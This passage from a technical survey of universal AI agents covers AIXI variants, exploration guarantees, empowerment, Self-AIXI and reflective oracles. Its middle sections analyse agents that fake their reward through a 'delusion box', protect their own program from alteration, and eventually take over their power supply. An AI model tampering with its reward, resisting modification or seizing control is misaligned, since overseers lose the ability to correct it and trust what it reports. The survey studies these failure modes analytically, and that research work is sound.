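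$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where η is a constant. The cap gives one-step expeditions at most half of Inq's actions, two-step expeditions at most a sixth and three-step expeditions at most a twelfth. Inq never commits itself to an expedition. It completes one only if the random choice favours that expedition at every step, which makes long ones rare. If it committed itself to long expeditions, its value would drop sharply each time it began one, and it could not meet the strong standard.

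The proof depends on the agent having a limited amount to learn. An agent whose initial beliefs have an entropy of 20 bits can expect to gain at most 20 bits of information, however long it lives. To keep the entropy finite, Cohen and colleagues use a prior that falls slightly faster with complexity than the usual $2^{-K}$. The expected gain from every expedition then goes to zero, and so does Inq's exploration. By then its predictions are accurate for every course of action within its horizon, including those it doesn't take, so maximising reward under ξ is nearly as good as maximising it in the true environment.

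Some of what Inq learns is irrelevant to reward. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a quantity similar to information gain that accounts for rewards, and proves that an agent learns to act optimally in the limit if and only if this quantity goes to zero. A reward-seeking agent therefore needs less curiosity than a knowledge-seeking one.

Cohen and colleagues tested Inq in AIXIjs against BayesExp and an agent that uses Thompson sampling, which picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Each grid had one cell that gave a reward of 1 on 75% of visits, and results were averaged over 50 runs. The three agents did about equally well on a 10 by 10 grid. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than the Thompson sampling agent, probably because that agent moves at random whenever the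 environment it has picked places the reward beyond its planning horizon of six steps. These grids are an easy test of curiosity, since exploring them well only requires visiting new cells, and they contained no traps.

### The danger of trying everything

The standards that Inq and BayesExp meet do not rule out disaster. An agent that destroys itself on its first step and receives a reward of 0 forever is strongly asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that meeting the strong standard practically guarantees such an end.

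They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. They then show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable plan in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. It does so infinitely often, for any given number of consecutive steps.

To see why, suppose the agent gave up on a plan after 50 attempts. There is a computable environment that has looked exactly like the true one so far, but in which the 51st attempt leads to maximal reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must make the 51st attempt. The same reasoning applies to the 52nd.

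The agent will try some plan that could destroy it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.00004, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if these opportunities stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that it ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which they define as being unable to reach its own destruction. They regard incapacitation as a severe loss of ability for an agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm. But the definition is so broad that it also covers an agent that has made itself indestructible.

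The theorem covers any event, not only destruction. If such an agent keeps getting opportunities to take over its own power supply, it will eventually do so, even though it places no value on control. For agents that meet only the weak standard, Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version, in which the opportunities may continue but must become rarer.

This makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look more reasonable. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it and so never found out, whereas a strongly asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have had to find out.

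As an alternative, they designed Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. They proved that Mentee asks for help less and less often and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Its exploration is therefore as safe as the mentor's, but it could still fall into a trap while pursuing reward on its own.

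An experiment in AIXIjs compared the agents on a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Mentee's mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson agent explored until they fell into traps. Mentee earned more than all three and more than its mentor, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Only Mentee had access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps, which gave it an advantage, so the result shows the value of that knowledge more than the quality of Mentee's own decisions.

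### Curiosity without control and control without curiosity

Knowledge-seeking and empowerment-seeking agents both ignore noise and avoid traps, and neither needs a reward, but their objectives differ. Two objects in a room can illustrate the difference. One is a switch with 16 settings, each of which lights a different lamp, and the agent knows exactly how it works. The other is a screen behind glass that always displays the same number. The agent can't change the number and knows only that it is between 1 and 16.

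| Object | Empowerment (bits) | Information gain on first use | Information gain on second use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with 16 known settings | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen with an unknown fixed number | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A knowledge-seeking agent reads the screen once and then has no use for it or the switch, while an agent that maximises empowerment ignores the screen and stays by the switch.

The table also shows that control is a more lasting goal than curiosity. Once a knowledge-seeking agent has learned everything within its reach, all its actions have the same value, so it has no reason to avoid a trap. An empowerment-seeking agent keeps avoiding the trap as long as it has any control to lose.

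### Where learning becomes control

The two objectives overlap when an agent doesn't know how its controls work. In the building where half the rooms have swapped "on" and "off" buttons, an agent that doesn't know which kind of room it is in has zero subjective empowerment for a single press. Learning which kind it is in raises this to 1 bit in either case.

A single press tells the agent which kind of room it is in. It gains 1 bit of information and from then on has 1 bit of control. In an information-theoretic identity known as the chain rule, the two quantities add up:

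$$I(A,N;E) = I(A;E) + I(N;E \mid A).$$

Here *A* is the action, drawn from a source distribution, *N* is the unknown environment and *E* is the next percept. The term *I*(*A*;*E*) is the agent's control under its current beliefs, and *I*(*N*;*E* | *A*) is its expected information gain. For the two buttons, their sum is always 1 bit when the agent presses both equally often. Suppose a sign on the door names the correct kind of room with some known reliability:

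| Reliability of the sign | Subjective empowerment (bits) | Information gain from a press |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Each bit of uncertainty the agent resolves about what the buttons do becomes a bit of control. An empowerment-seeking agent that plans at least one step ahead will therefore press a button even when the press itself gives it no control, because it expects to gain control afterwards. An agent that considered only the link between its current action and the next percept would find zero bits of control and have no reason to act.

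Learning can also lower an agent's empowerment. Suppose a switch is equally likely to work perfectly or to be dead and leave its lamp off. Before testing it, the agent has about 0.32 bits of subjective empowerment. A conclusive test raises this to 1 bit if the switch works and lowers it to zero if the switch is dead. The average is 0.5 bits, so the test is still worth making.

An agent that seeks control will investigate buttons and switches in this way, but it has no reason to read the number behind the glass unless the number might help it control something. Much like AIXI, it explores as a means to an end, and it can stop exploring for the same reason. It stops when the next experiment is likely to fail and would reduce its control in the meantime.

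### The delusion box

All these agents judge their success by what they observe, and a capable agent may find ways to alter what it observes. Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors. As part of each action, the agent sends the box a short program that can replace the incoming observation with anything the agent chooses. They compare four agents that reason in the same way as AIXI and have already learned that the box probably exists.

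| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, once | Fakes those observations if this is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Each observation it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
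| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use |

The reward-seeking agent may use the box without being certain that it works. If it expects an average reward of *r* without the box, it will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − *r*) to the box working, if not sooner. For *r* = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. The agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations and so can no longer see the world.

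The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box because it wrote the program and already knows what the box will show. Orseau told Muehlhauser that rewards are easy to fake but knowledge is not. His first agent was a partial exception because it could still become addicted to random noise, which he accepted might also be called "self-delusion". The 2013 version fixes this.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's own program, so that the agent can in effect die. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can now lose reward only by losing the program that keeps the box running. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is identical to the survival agent's. The goal-seeking agent may try to use its box in safety, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent needs information about the world to stay safe, but real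 information leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, but survival alone gives it no utility.

Ring and Orseau present these conclusions as "arguments" and mostly do not prove them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* still treats it as established that AIXI would eventually take over its reward, and gives this as the reason nobody could use AIXI for arbitrary tasks. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but their comparison supports the narrower claim that such an agent would pursue its objective in the real world. It would do what people asked only by coincidence.

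### A delusion box for an agent that seeks control

Ring and Orseau did not consider empowerment, but an agent that maximizes it would choose a delusion box in the following example. Suppose that the agent has a sensor with 256 possible readings, or 8 bits. In one room, it can operate a machine with four visible settings, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. In another room, it has a delusion box that can produce any of the 256 readings on command, which gives it log₂ 256 = 8 bits.

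No real machine could change this preference, because empowerment through an 8-bit sensor cannot exceed 8 bits for a single observation, and the box already reaches that limit. A control room for an entire city would at best equal it. The agent would also have no reason to keep the box running, because empowerment depends on what the agent could do. The agent would only need to have the box within reach and keep anyone from taking it away.

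The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, might experiment with the same box until it understood how the box worked, and then lose interest. An observation that it can predict perfectly from its own action has no value to it, although such an observation is ideal for an agent that seeks control.

An agent can therefore have complete control over its observations without having any control over the external world. A proof that some universal agent maximises empowerment would not show which kind of control it seeks, unless the proof also ruled out devices like the box.

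One possible remedy is to measure control over the world as the agent models it, instead of over its sensor readings. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach for utility functions in general. By that measure the machine would still give 2 bits, and the box would give none if only the state of the outside world counted. The approach fails if the model is inaccurate, as in the paper's example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Empowerment has a further difficulty, because the memory inside the delusion box is also part of the world and the agent can set it to any of 256 values. A measure that counted every part of the world equally would again give the box 8 bits, so someone has to decide which parts count.

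## Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI chooses each action by working out its best response to everything that might follow, repeating this from scratch at every step. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero avoid some of this work by training a network to predict the moves that their own search will recommend. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues extended this idea in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, compares only the actions available now and replaces all further planning with a prediction of its own behaviour.

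### How the agent chooses

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture environment ξ and adds a list of policies that it thinks it may be following. Each policy π has a weight $\omega_\pi$, and the weighted average is the policy mixture ζ:

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega_\pi\, \pi(a \mid h).$$

At every step the agent goes through the same loop:

1. For each available action, it estimates the expected reward of taking that action now and acting as ζ predicts from then on.
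2. It takes the action with the highest estimate.
3. It multiplies each policy's weight by π(*a* | *h*)/ζ(*a* | *h*), so policies that predicted the action well gain weight, and it updates ξ on the new percept as usual.

The whole decision rule is

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

Self-AIXI's rule uses Q indexed by ζ in place of AIXI's Q*. AIXI values an action on the assumption that it will act as well as possible afterward, while Self-AIXI assumes it will act as it predicts it will. Self-AIXI's rule contains no KL divergence or empowerment term, but Hayashi and Takahashi added a KL term in 2025.

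Suppose an agent stands outside a room at the start of every round. If it stays out, it gets a reward of 0.5. If it goes in, it has to pull one of two levers, a good one that gives 1 or a bad one that gives 0. The agent knows all this, and for simplicity it cares only about the current round. But it doesn't know which of two policies it follows.

| Candidate policy | Chance of going in | Chance of pulling the good lever once inside |
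|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 90% |
| Careless | 40% | 30% |

The two candidates start with equal weights. Going in is twice as likely under "careful", so if the agent goes in, the odds become 2 to 1 for "careful". It would then expect to pull the good lever with probability 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.70. That is more than 0.5, so it goes in. Once inside, it compares a lever worth 1 with a lever worth 0 and pulls the good one. Pulling the good lever is three times as likely under "careful", so the odds rise to 6 to 1. Each further round multiplies the odds by 6.

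| Round | Weight of "careful" before | Estimated value of going in | Weight of "careful" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.995 |

The agent always does slightly better than its self-model, ζ, because it picks the best action when ζ would sometimes pick a worse one. It then learns from its own actions. Catt and colleagues describe this as an agent predicting its own small improvements.

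The first estimate depends on updating ζ before comparing the actions, so that going in counts as evidence of being careful. One formula in the 2023 paper omits this update and would give 0.60 instead of 0.70, so the agent would stay out if staying out had a value of 0.65. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, think the formula was probably unintended because it conflicts with the rest of the 2023 paper.

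The agent earns 1 in every round, but the estimates in the table approach only 0.90 because neither candidate is the policy it follows. If the list also contained a policy that always goes in and pulls the good lever, that policy would reach a weight of 99% after 26 rounds, even from a starting weight of 1%, and the estimate would approach 1.

### What the theorems say

The main theorem of Catt and colleagues states that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's:

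$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h)\big] \to 0.$$

A policy's Legg–Hutter score is its value under ξ, so the gap in intelligence, measured from the current history onwards, also goes to zero. A further theorem replaces ξ with the true environment, under the extra condition that ξ becomes accurate about what AIXI would experience if it took over from Self-AIXI.

Both theorems compare the agents from the situation Self-AIXI has reached, even if that is a trap, so they do not show that the two agents receive the same total reward over their lifetimes.

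The main proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list, a "grain of truth" assumption about the agent itself. Under this assumption, the agent learns to predict its own behaviour along the history it produces. Because it always takes the action that looks best one step ahead, and ζ comes to match its behaviour, hardly any single change of action could improve on ζ.

We can conclude that ζ is nearly optimal only if the agent also correctly judges what it would do after actions it doesn't take. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The assumption concerns the shortfall, which is the difference between the best achievable value and the value of acting as ζ predicts. Under this assumption, the average shortfall after the worst possible action is at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent takes, where 1 + α must be smaller than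 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.95, the first shortfall can be up to about 5% larger than the second.

Under this condition, a possible one-step improvement of at most β limits the total shortfall to

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}.$$

For γ = 0.95 and α = 0.01, a one-step improvement of 0.001 corresponds to a shortfall of at most about 0.025. The shortfall goes to zero as β does. Catt and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic classes of environments.

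Hutter had shown that if any policy can learn to be optimal in every environment of a class, AIXI does so as well. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI inherits this "self-optimising" property if its list of policies contains such policies and the value of its self-model, ζ, falls short of theirs by an amount that vanishes over time. The assumption about ζ, which AIXI does not need, is strong because it requires the self-model to perform about as well as the policies that the agent is supposed to match. Catt and colleagues had not found interesting classes that satisfy it.

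### Why an agent may not trust itself

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the 2023 paper gives no example of a list that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, and that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". He illustrates the second problem with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but an agent that isn't sure it would choose to swim may stay on the beach and never find out whether it would.

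The lever room gives the same result if "careless" starts with nine times the weight of "careful". Going in would shift the odds to 9 to 2, which puts the chance of pulling the good lever at 0.41, so the agent stays out. Staying out is three times as likely under "careless", so the odds rise to 27 to 1. In the next round, the estimated chance of pulling the good lever after going in falls to 0.34, which gives the agent more reason to stay out again.

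Adding the agent's own policy to the list may not help. Suppose this policy always stays out but would pull the good lever if it were ever inside. It predicts every action correctly, so its weight approaches 1. But it assigns probability zero to going in, so when the agent considers going in, the update removes this policy from the mixture and the estimate depends only on "careful" and "careless". The agent ends up predicting its own actions perfectly but earning 0.5 per round, while AIXI would earn 1. The off-policy condition rules this case out, because the shortfall is about 0.6 after going in and zero after staying out.

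AIXI goes in because it assumes it will control its later actions. Wyeth sees a trade-off, since the same assumption stops AIXI from learning that something else, such as radiation damaging its hardware, might change its actions. He proposed a more transparent condition, under which an agent would be nearly optimal if it was confident enough that it would keep choosing the best action one step at a time. He later marked his theorem as broken, because the agent can still underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

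### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

A list that contains the agent's own policy is hard to build, because the agent computes its policy from the list. If the list holds all computable policies, the mixture of them is not computable. An agent that relies on this mixture may not be computable either, so its own policy may be missing from the list. Enlarging the list makes the mixture even harder to compute.

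Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. It answers whether a given program will produce a given output with a probability above some number *p*. The programs may also consult the oracle, which seems to allow a contradiction. A program could ask whether it is more likely than not to output "left" and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers, which would make any definite "yes" or "no" false.

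The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly *p*. Here it answers "yes" half the time, so the program outputs "left" with probability one half, which is exactly the value of *p* that allows a random answer.

Wyeth and colleagues use the list of all policies that a program can compute with one such oracle. They prove that this list contains every computable policy, a mixture ζ that gives every listed policy some weight, and a version of Self-AIXI that uses ζ. This version may have to choose at random between equally good actions. The proof covers environment mixtures whose probabilities a program can calculate to any chosen precision, and environments that use the same oracle.

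*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their percepts and their own actions with a single joint model. In such a model, an agent's actions can be evidence about its environment, such as how a copy of the agent will act. Self-AIXI uses separate models for percepts and actions. Wyeth argues that this difference matters less than it seems if both kinds of model draw on everything computable with the oracle. Each then assigns any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other assigns, so experience can override the initial difference.

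These agents remain idealised. Some reflective oracles are limit computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a planning agent based on such an oracle therefore has a randomised algorithm whose answers improve the longer it runs. But the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

A reflective oracle ensures the grain of truth but does not establish the off-policy condition. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody had shown this condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

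### The repair with random actions

In February 2026, Kim and Lee removed the off-policy condition by making the agent pick an action at random with a small probability τ. Otherwise, the agent still takes the action with the highest estimate.

If τ is 10% in the lever room, the agent goes in at least 5% of the time, and once inside it pulls the good lever 95% of the time. Going in no longer removes its own policy from the mixture. As that policy gains weight, the estimate for going in approaches 0.95, and the agent starts to prefer the room. From then on it earns about 0.93 per round on average, losing the other 0.07 to its random actions.

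The general proof uses the fact that every sequence of *k* actions now has a probability of at least (τ/*m*)ᵏ, where *m* is the number of available actions. With τ = 10% and two actions, any three-step detour has at least a 1 in 8,000 chance. The agent's prediction error on such a detour is therefore at most some thousands of times its error along its own path, so as the error along the path goes to zero, the error on the detour does too. Very long detours matter little because discounting gives almost no weight to rewards far enough ahead.

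The random actions leave a permanent shortfall of at most

$$\frac{2\tau}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 0.04 for τ = 0.1% and γ = 0.95. Kim and Lee's agent still needs its own policy on its list, and they too suggest a reflective oracle for this.

Their guarantee compares the agent with the best policy in the true environment, a higher standard than AIXI's performance, since AIXI can stop exploring too early. But the agent also faces the danger that Cohen and colleagues found in agents that try everything. If one of two actions is fatal and τ is 1%, the agent takes the fatal action by chance within 200 steps on average.

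The guarantee also assumes that the agent learns from its own history. Kim and Lee's paper is mainly about a related agent called AIQI, which predicts its future reward directly, without a model of its environment. They prove that AIQI can fail if it learns from another policy's history. In the lever room, for example, an agent that learned from a careless predecessor's history would predict that going in earns 0.3 on average, and would stay out.

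### Experiments

In the appendix of their paper, Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction by comparing two versions of MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI. The program estimates the value of an action by simulating many possible futures. The original version picks its later actions in these simulations at random, while the self-predicting version picks them from a learned model of its own behaviour. Each version ran once in each of five small environments for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per step. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

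| Environment | Original version | Self-predicting version |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The self-predicting version did better in the first three environments, and Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the two games. With a single run per environment, it is hard to tell how much of any difference is luck. Catt and colleagues add that the original version can also reach optimal performance in the three environments where it lagged, given more data and computing time. The self-predicting version's advantage is therefore speed, which fits the idea that an agent's simulations are more informative when it predicts its later actions well.

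The experiment does not directly test Self-AIXI, because both programs still searched several steps ahead. Each also took about 200 random actions, mostly early in the run. These random actions make the programs more like Kim and Lee's agent than the one in the original theorem, although Kim and Lee keep the rate of random actions constant.

Catt and colleagues hope that large language models could one day serve as the predictors in such an agent. They also see a safety advantage in being able to inspect the agent's self-model separately from its beliefs about the world. But they say that an agent with a black-box predictor in place of the Bayesian mixture would lose both this advantage and the mathematical guarantees.

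### Equal value without equal behaviour

Self-AIXI converges to AIXI in value, but their policies can still differ. Suppose two buttons always give a reward of 1. AIXI's rule allows either, so one AIXI might always press the left button while a Self-AIXI always presses the right one. The value gap is zero from the first step, but the agents never take the same action, and the KL divergence between their policies is infinite at every step.

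Conversely, if two policies produce nearly the same probabilities for every possible future in the same environment, their values must be nearly equal. If no event differs in probability by more than 0.01, the values differ by at most 0.01.

| What one compares | What becomes equal | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ζ and Self-AIXI's own policy | Predicted behaviour along the agent's own history | Own policy on the list |
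| Self-AIXI and AIXI | Expected value under ξ | Own policy on the list, sensible off-policy |
| Self-AIXI with random actions and the best policy | Value, up to a small remainder | Own policy and true environment on the lists |
| Self-AIXI's actions and AIXI's | Nothing in general | None of the above is enough |

Self-AIXI can thus have an excellent model of itself and match AIXI's value while behaving differently from AIXI forever. A KL term like the one Hayashi and Takahashi added compares policies, so proving that the values converge does not show that this term goes to zero.

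## The argument that AIXI maximises variational empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi argue that the KL term they added to Self-AIXI is one half of variational empowerment, so an agent that learns to act like AIXI would maximise empowerment along the way. If they are right, a universal agent pursues control in addition to reward. Their paper contains no experiments, so the claim rests on a derivation that is short enough to check by hand:

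1. Add a term to Self-AIXI's rule that compares AIXI's policy π* with the agent's self-model ζ.
2. Write variational empowerment as the mutual information between actions and outcomes, minus the error of the decoder that guesses the actions from the outcomes.
3. Put π* in the place of the correct posterior over actions, and ζ in the place of the decoder. The decoder's error then becomes the KL divergence between π* and ζ, added up over the *k* steps of the horizon:

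$$\text{variational empowerment} = \max_{\zeta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*}_{i}\,\|\,\zeta_{i})\Big] + \text{empowerment}.$$

4. Since Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, the divergence goes to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

The variational bound in step 2 is standard and correct. The problems lie in the added term, the use of policies as posterior and decoder, and the conclusion drawn from convergence. The paper also claims that AIXI's planning is equivalent to active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, which must be checked separately.

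### The added term and its sign

With the extra term, the agent takes the action that maximises

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)},$$

where λ sets the strength of the term. The abstract calls it one of Self-AIXI's "established terms", but the rule that Catt and colleagues published doesn't contain it. Hayashi and Takahashi themselves say that setting λ to zero recovers the original agent. Catt and colleagues do mention KL divergence when they remark that Self-AIXI should still perform well if its list contains a policy close to the optimal one. That is a condition on the list, and the agent doesn't maximise it. Wyeth and colleagues and Kim and Lee also define Self-AIXI without the term. The derivation is therefore about a new agent.

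The term is supposed to draw this agent towards AIXI's policy, but a positive λ pushes it away. Suppose two actions have equal value, AIXI breaks the tie by taking the first action 90% of the time, and the agent's self-model gives each action a probability of 50%.

| | Action one | Action two |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI's policy π* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Self-model ζ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ln(π*/ζ) | 0.59 | −1.61 |
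| Change in score if λ = 0.1 | −0.06 | +0.16 |
| Change in score if λ = −0.1 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

With the positive λ, the agent takes action two, which AIXI usually avoids. The scores differ by about 2.2λ, and values lie between 0 and 1. Once λ exceeds roughly 0.46, the agent would take action two even if it estimated action one's value at 1 and action two's at 0.

This gets worse when ζ learns. Suppose ζ tracks how often the agent has taken each action. As long as ζ gives action one a probability below 90%, a positive λ makes the agent take action two, which lowers ζ's estimate for action one further. By the time the estimate falls to 1%, the divergence between π* and ζ has grown from 0.53 to about 5.5 bits. With a negative λ, the agent takes action one until ζ's estimate for it reaches 90%, then mixes the two actions to keep it there. The paper's appendix describes π* as a stable fixed point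 of the new rule, which is true in this example only if λ is negative.

In the appendix, λ is positive where Hayashi and Takahashi define the rule and negative where they discuss how strong the term should be. The positive sign could be a slip, since the rule needs a negative λ. But the same λ also multiplies the KL divergence in their loss function for Self-AIXI, where it needs to be positive. If the agent minimises that loss, a negative λ rewards it for having a self-model far from π*.

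A further problem is that AIXI's policy is normally deterministic. An action that AIXI never takes has probability zero under π*, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the action's score is infinitely high if λ is positive and infinitely low if λ is negative. With a negative λ, the agent therefore copies AIXI from the first step. It would have to know AIXI's policy already, but Self-AIXI was designed to avoid the planning that produces this policy. The appendix describes π* as unknown and refers to the agent's current guess of it, but doesn't explain how the agent makes that guess.

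Hayashi and Takahashi suggest that when π* is deterministic, the term is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choice. This is true of the full KL divergence, which sums over all actions and so has one value for the whole situation, but not of the logarithm in their rule. Subtracting the same number from every action's score doesn't change which action is chosen, so on this reading the agent is ordinary Self-AIXI. This fixes the rule but leaves it without any drive towards π* or control.

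### Policies in place of posteriors

Hayashi and Takahashi equate the policy, which gives the probability of an action before its outcome, with the posterior, which gives the probability of that action once the outcome is known.

In their notation the outcome is the whole later history, which includes the agent's actions, so the correct posterior gives probability 1 to the actions taken. Empowerment then has the same value everywhere, as it does for an agent that remembers everything it has done. It is fairer to assume that they meant the outcome to be only the later percepts.

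Suppose AIXI takes action one 90% of the time, as before. Each action normally leads to the outcome with the same number, but 10% of the time it leads to the other outcome.

| | Probability of this outcome | Posterior for action one | Policy for action one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome one | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Outcome two | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

After outcome two, either the agent took its usual action and the result was reversed, or it took its rare action and the result was normal. Each case has probability 0.09, so the posterior probability of the usual action is one half, while its probability under the policy is still 0.9.

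The policy is the average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. For a single step, the posterior can therefore equal the policy after every outcome only if outcomes carry no information about actions, which means the mutual information between them is zero. So the step meant to connect AIXI to empowerment holds only where the agent has no influence for empowerment to measure.

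Over several steps, the policy can respond to earlier percepts, and the same substitution produces a different quantity. In the formula for mutual information, replace the posterior with the product of the policy's probabilities. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{\prod_i \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})}{p(a_1,\dots,a_k)}\right] = \sum_i I(A_i; O_{<i} \mid A_{<i}),$$

where $O_{<i}$ stands for the percepts before action *i*. This is directed information from observations to actions, which Abel and colleagues call plasticity. The agent that merely copies coin tosses would score 1 bit per toss. So over longer horizons the derivation measures how strongly the world influences the agent, which is the reverse of empowerment.

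Using ζ as the decoder causes a related problem, because ζ predicts the action without seeing the outcome. For one step, with actions drawn from π*, the variational bound with such a decoder is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{\zeta(a \mid h)}{\pi^{*}(a \mid h)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\zeta).$$

This quantity is never above zero. The paper's formula adds the mutual information to it, but a decoder that ignores outcomes can't capture any of that information. In the example, where the mutual information is 0.21 bits, the two calculations compare as follows:

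| Decoder | Bits by the paper's formula | Bits in the actual bound |
|---|---|---|
| ζ = (0.5, 0.5) | −0.32 | −0.53 |
| ζ = (0.9, 0.1), a perfect self-model | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Correct posterior | | 0.21 |

Even a perfect self-model only brings the bound up to zero. To get the remaining 0.21 bits, the decoder has to use the outcome.

The table uses the mutual information under AIXI's own policy. Some lines of the paper instead use the maximum over all source distributions, which is 0.53 bits here. An agent reaches that maximum by taking each action half the time, so its correct posterior differs from the one for π*.

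### From convergence to maximal empowerment

Even if the formula is right, Hayashi and Takahashi still have to show that the KL term vanishes, which they do with two loss functions. They apply a softmax separately to AIXI's and Self-AIXI's action values, making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. AIXI's loss is the average of −ln *p* over its softmax probabilities *p*. Self-AIXI's loss is the same average over its own softmax probabilities, plus λ times the KL divergence between π* and ζ.

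These probabilities differ from the agents' policies. If one action has a value of 1 and another a value of 0, AIXI always takes the better action, but the softmax gives that action a probability of only 73%. The paper shows that the most probable action under the softmax is the one AIXI takes, but later treats the softmax and the policy as the same distribution.

AIXI's loss is the entropy of the softmax, which depends only on the differences between values, so it also doesn't measure how well AIXI does. With two actions, the loss is 1 bit whether both have a value of 1 or both have a value of 0.

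The paper then states that, in the limit,

$$|\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIXI}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{Self-AIXI}}| = \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\zeta) = 0,$$

and concludes that the divergence goes to zero. With λ = 0, the middle expression is zero whatever the divergence is. But λ = 0 is the original Self-AIXI, the agent for which Catt and colleagues proved convergence. For any other λ, the theorem would have to be proved again. Hayashi and Takahashi argue only that the guarantees should survive, because the logarithm in the new term is zero once ζ equals π*. That would make π* a resting point, but the agent still has to reach it.

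The original theorem is also about values, and agents with equal value can keep taking different actions, so the divergence may never shrink. Even convergence in value can fail. Meulemans and colleagues studied agents that keep separate models of themselves and their environment and plan a fixed number of steps ahead. They proved that for any number of steps, there is a computable environment and a reference machine for which the agent never converges to the optimal planner. They add that Self-AIXI therefore "does not always converge to AIXI". They chose the reference machine to make the proof work, so the theorem doesn't establish how common such failures are. But the agent starts from a Solomonoff prior, so an unusual list of environments doesn't explain the failure.

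The random actions that Kim and Lee introduced remove this obstacle to near-optimal value, but they also keep the divergence above zero. Suppose there are two actions, AIXI always takes the better one, and the agent acts at random 10% of the time. A perfect self-model then assigns the better action a probability of 95%, so the divergence from AIXI's policy stays at about 0.07 bits per step.

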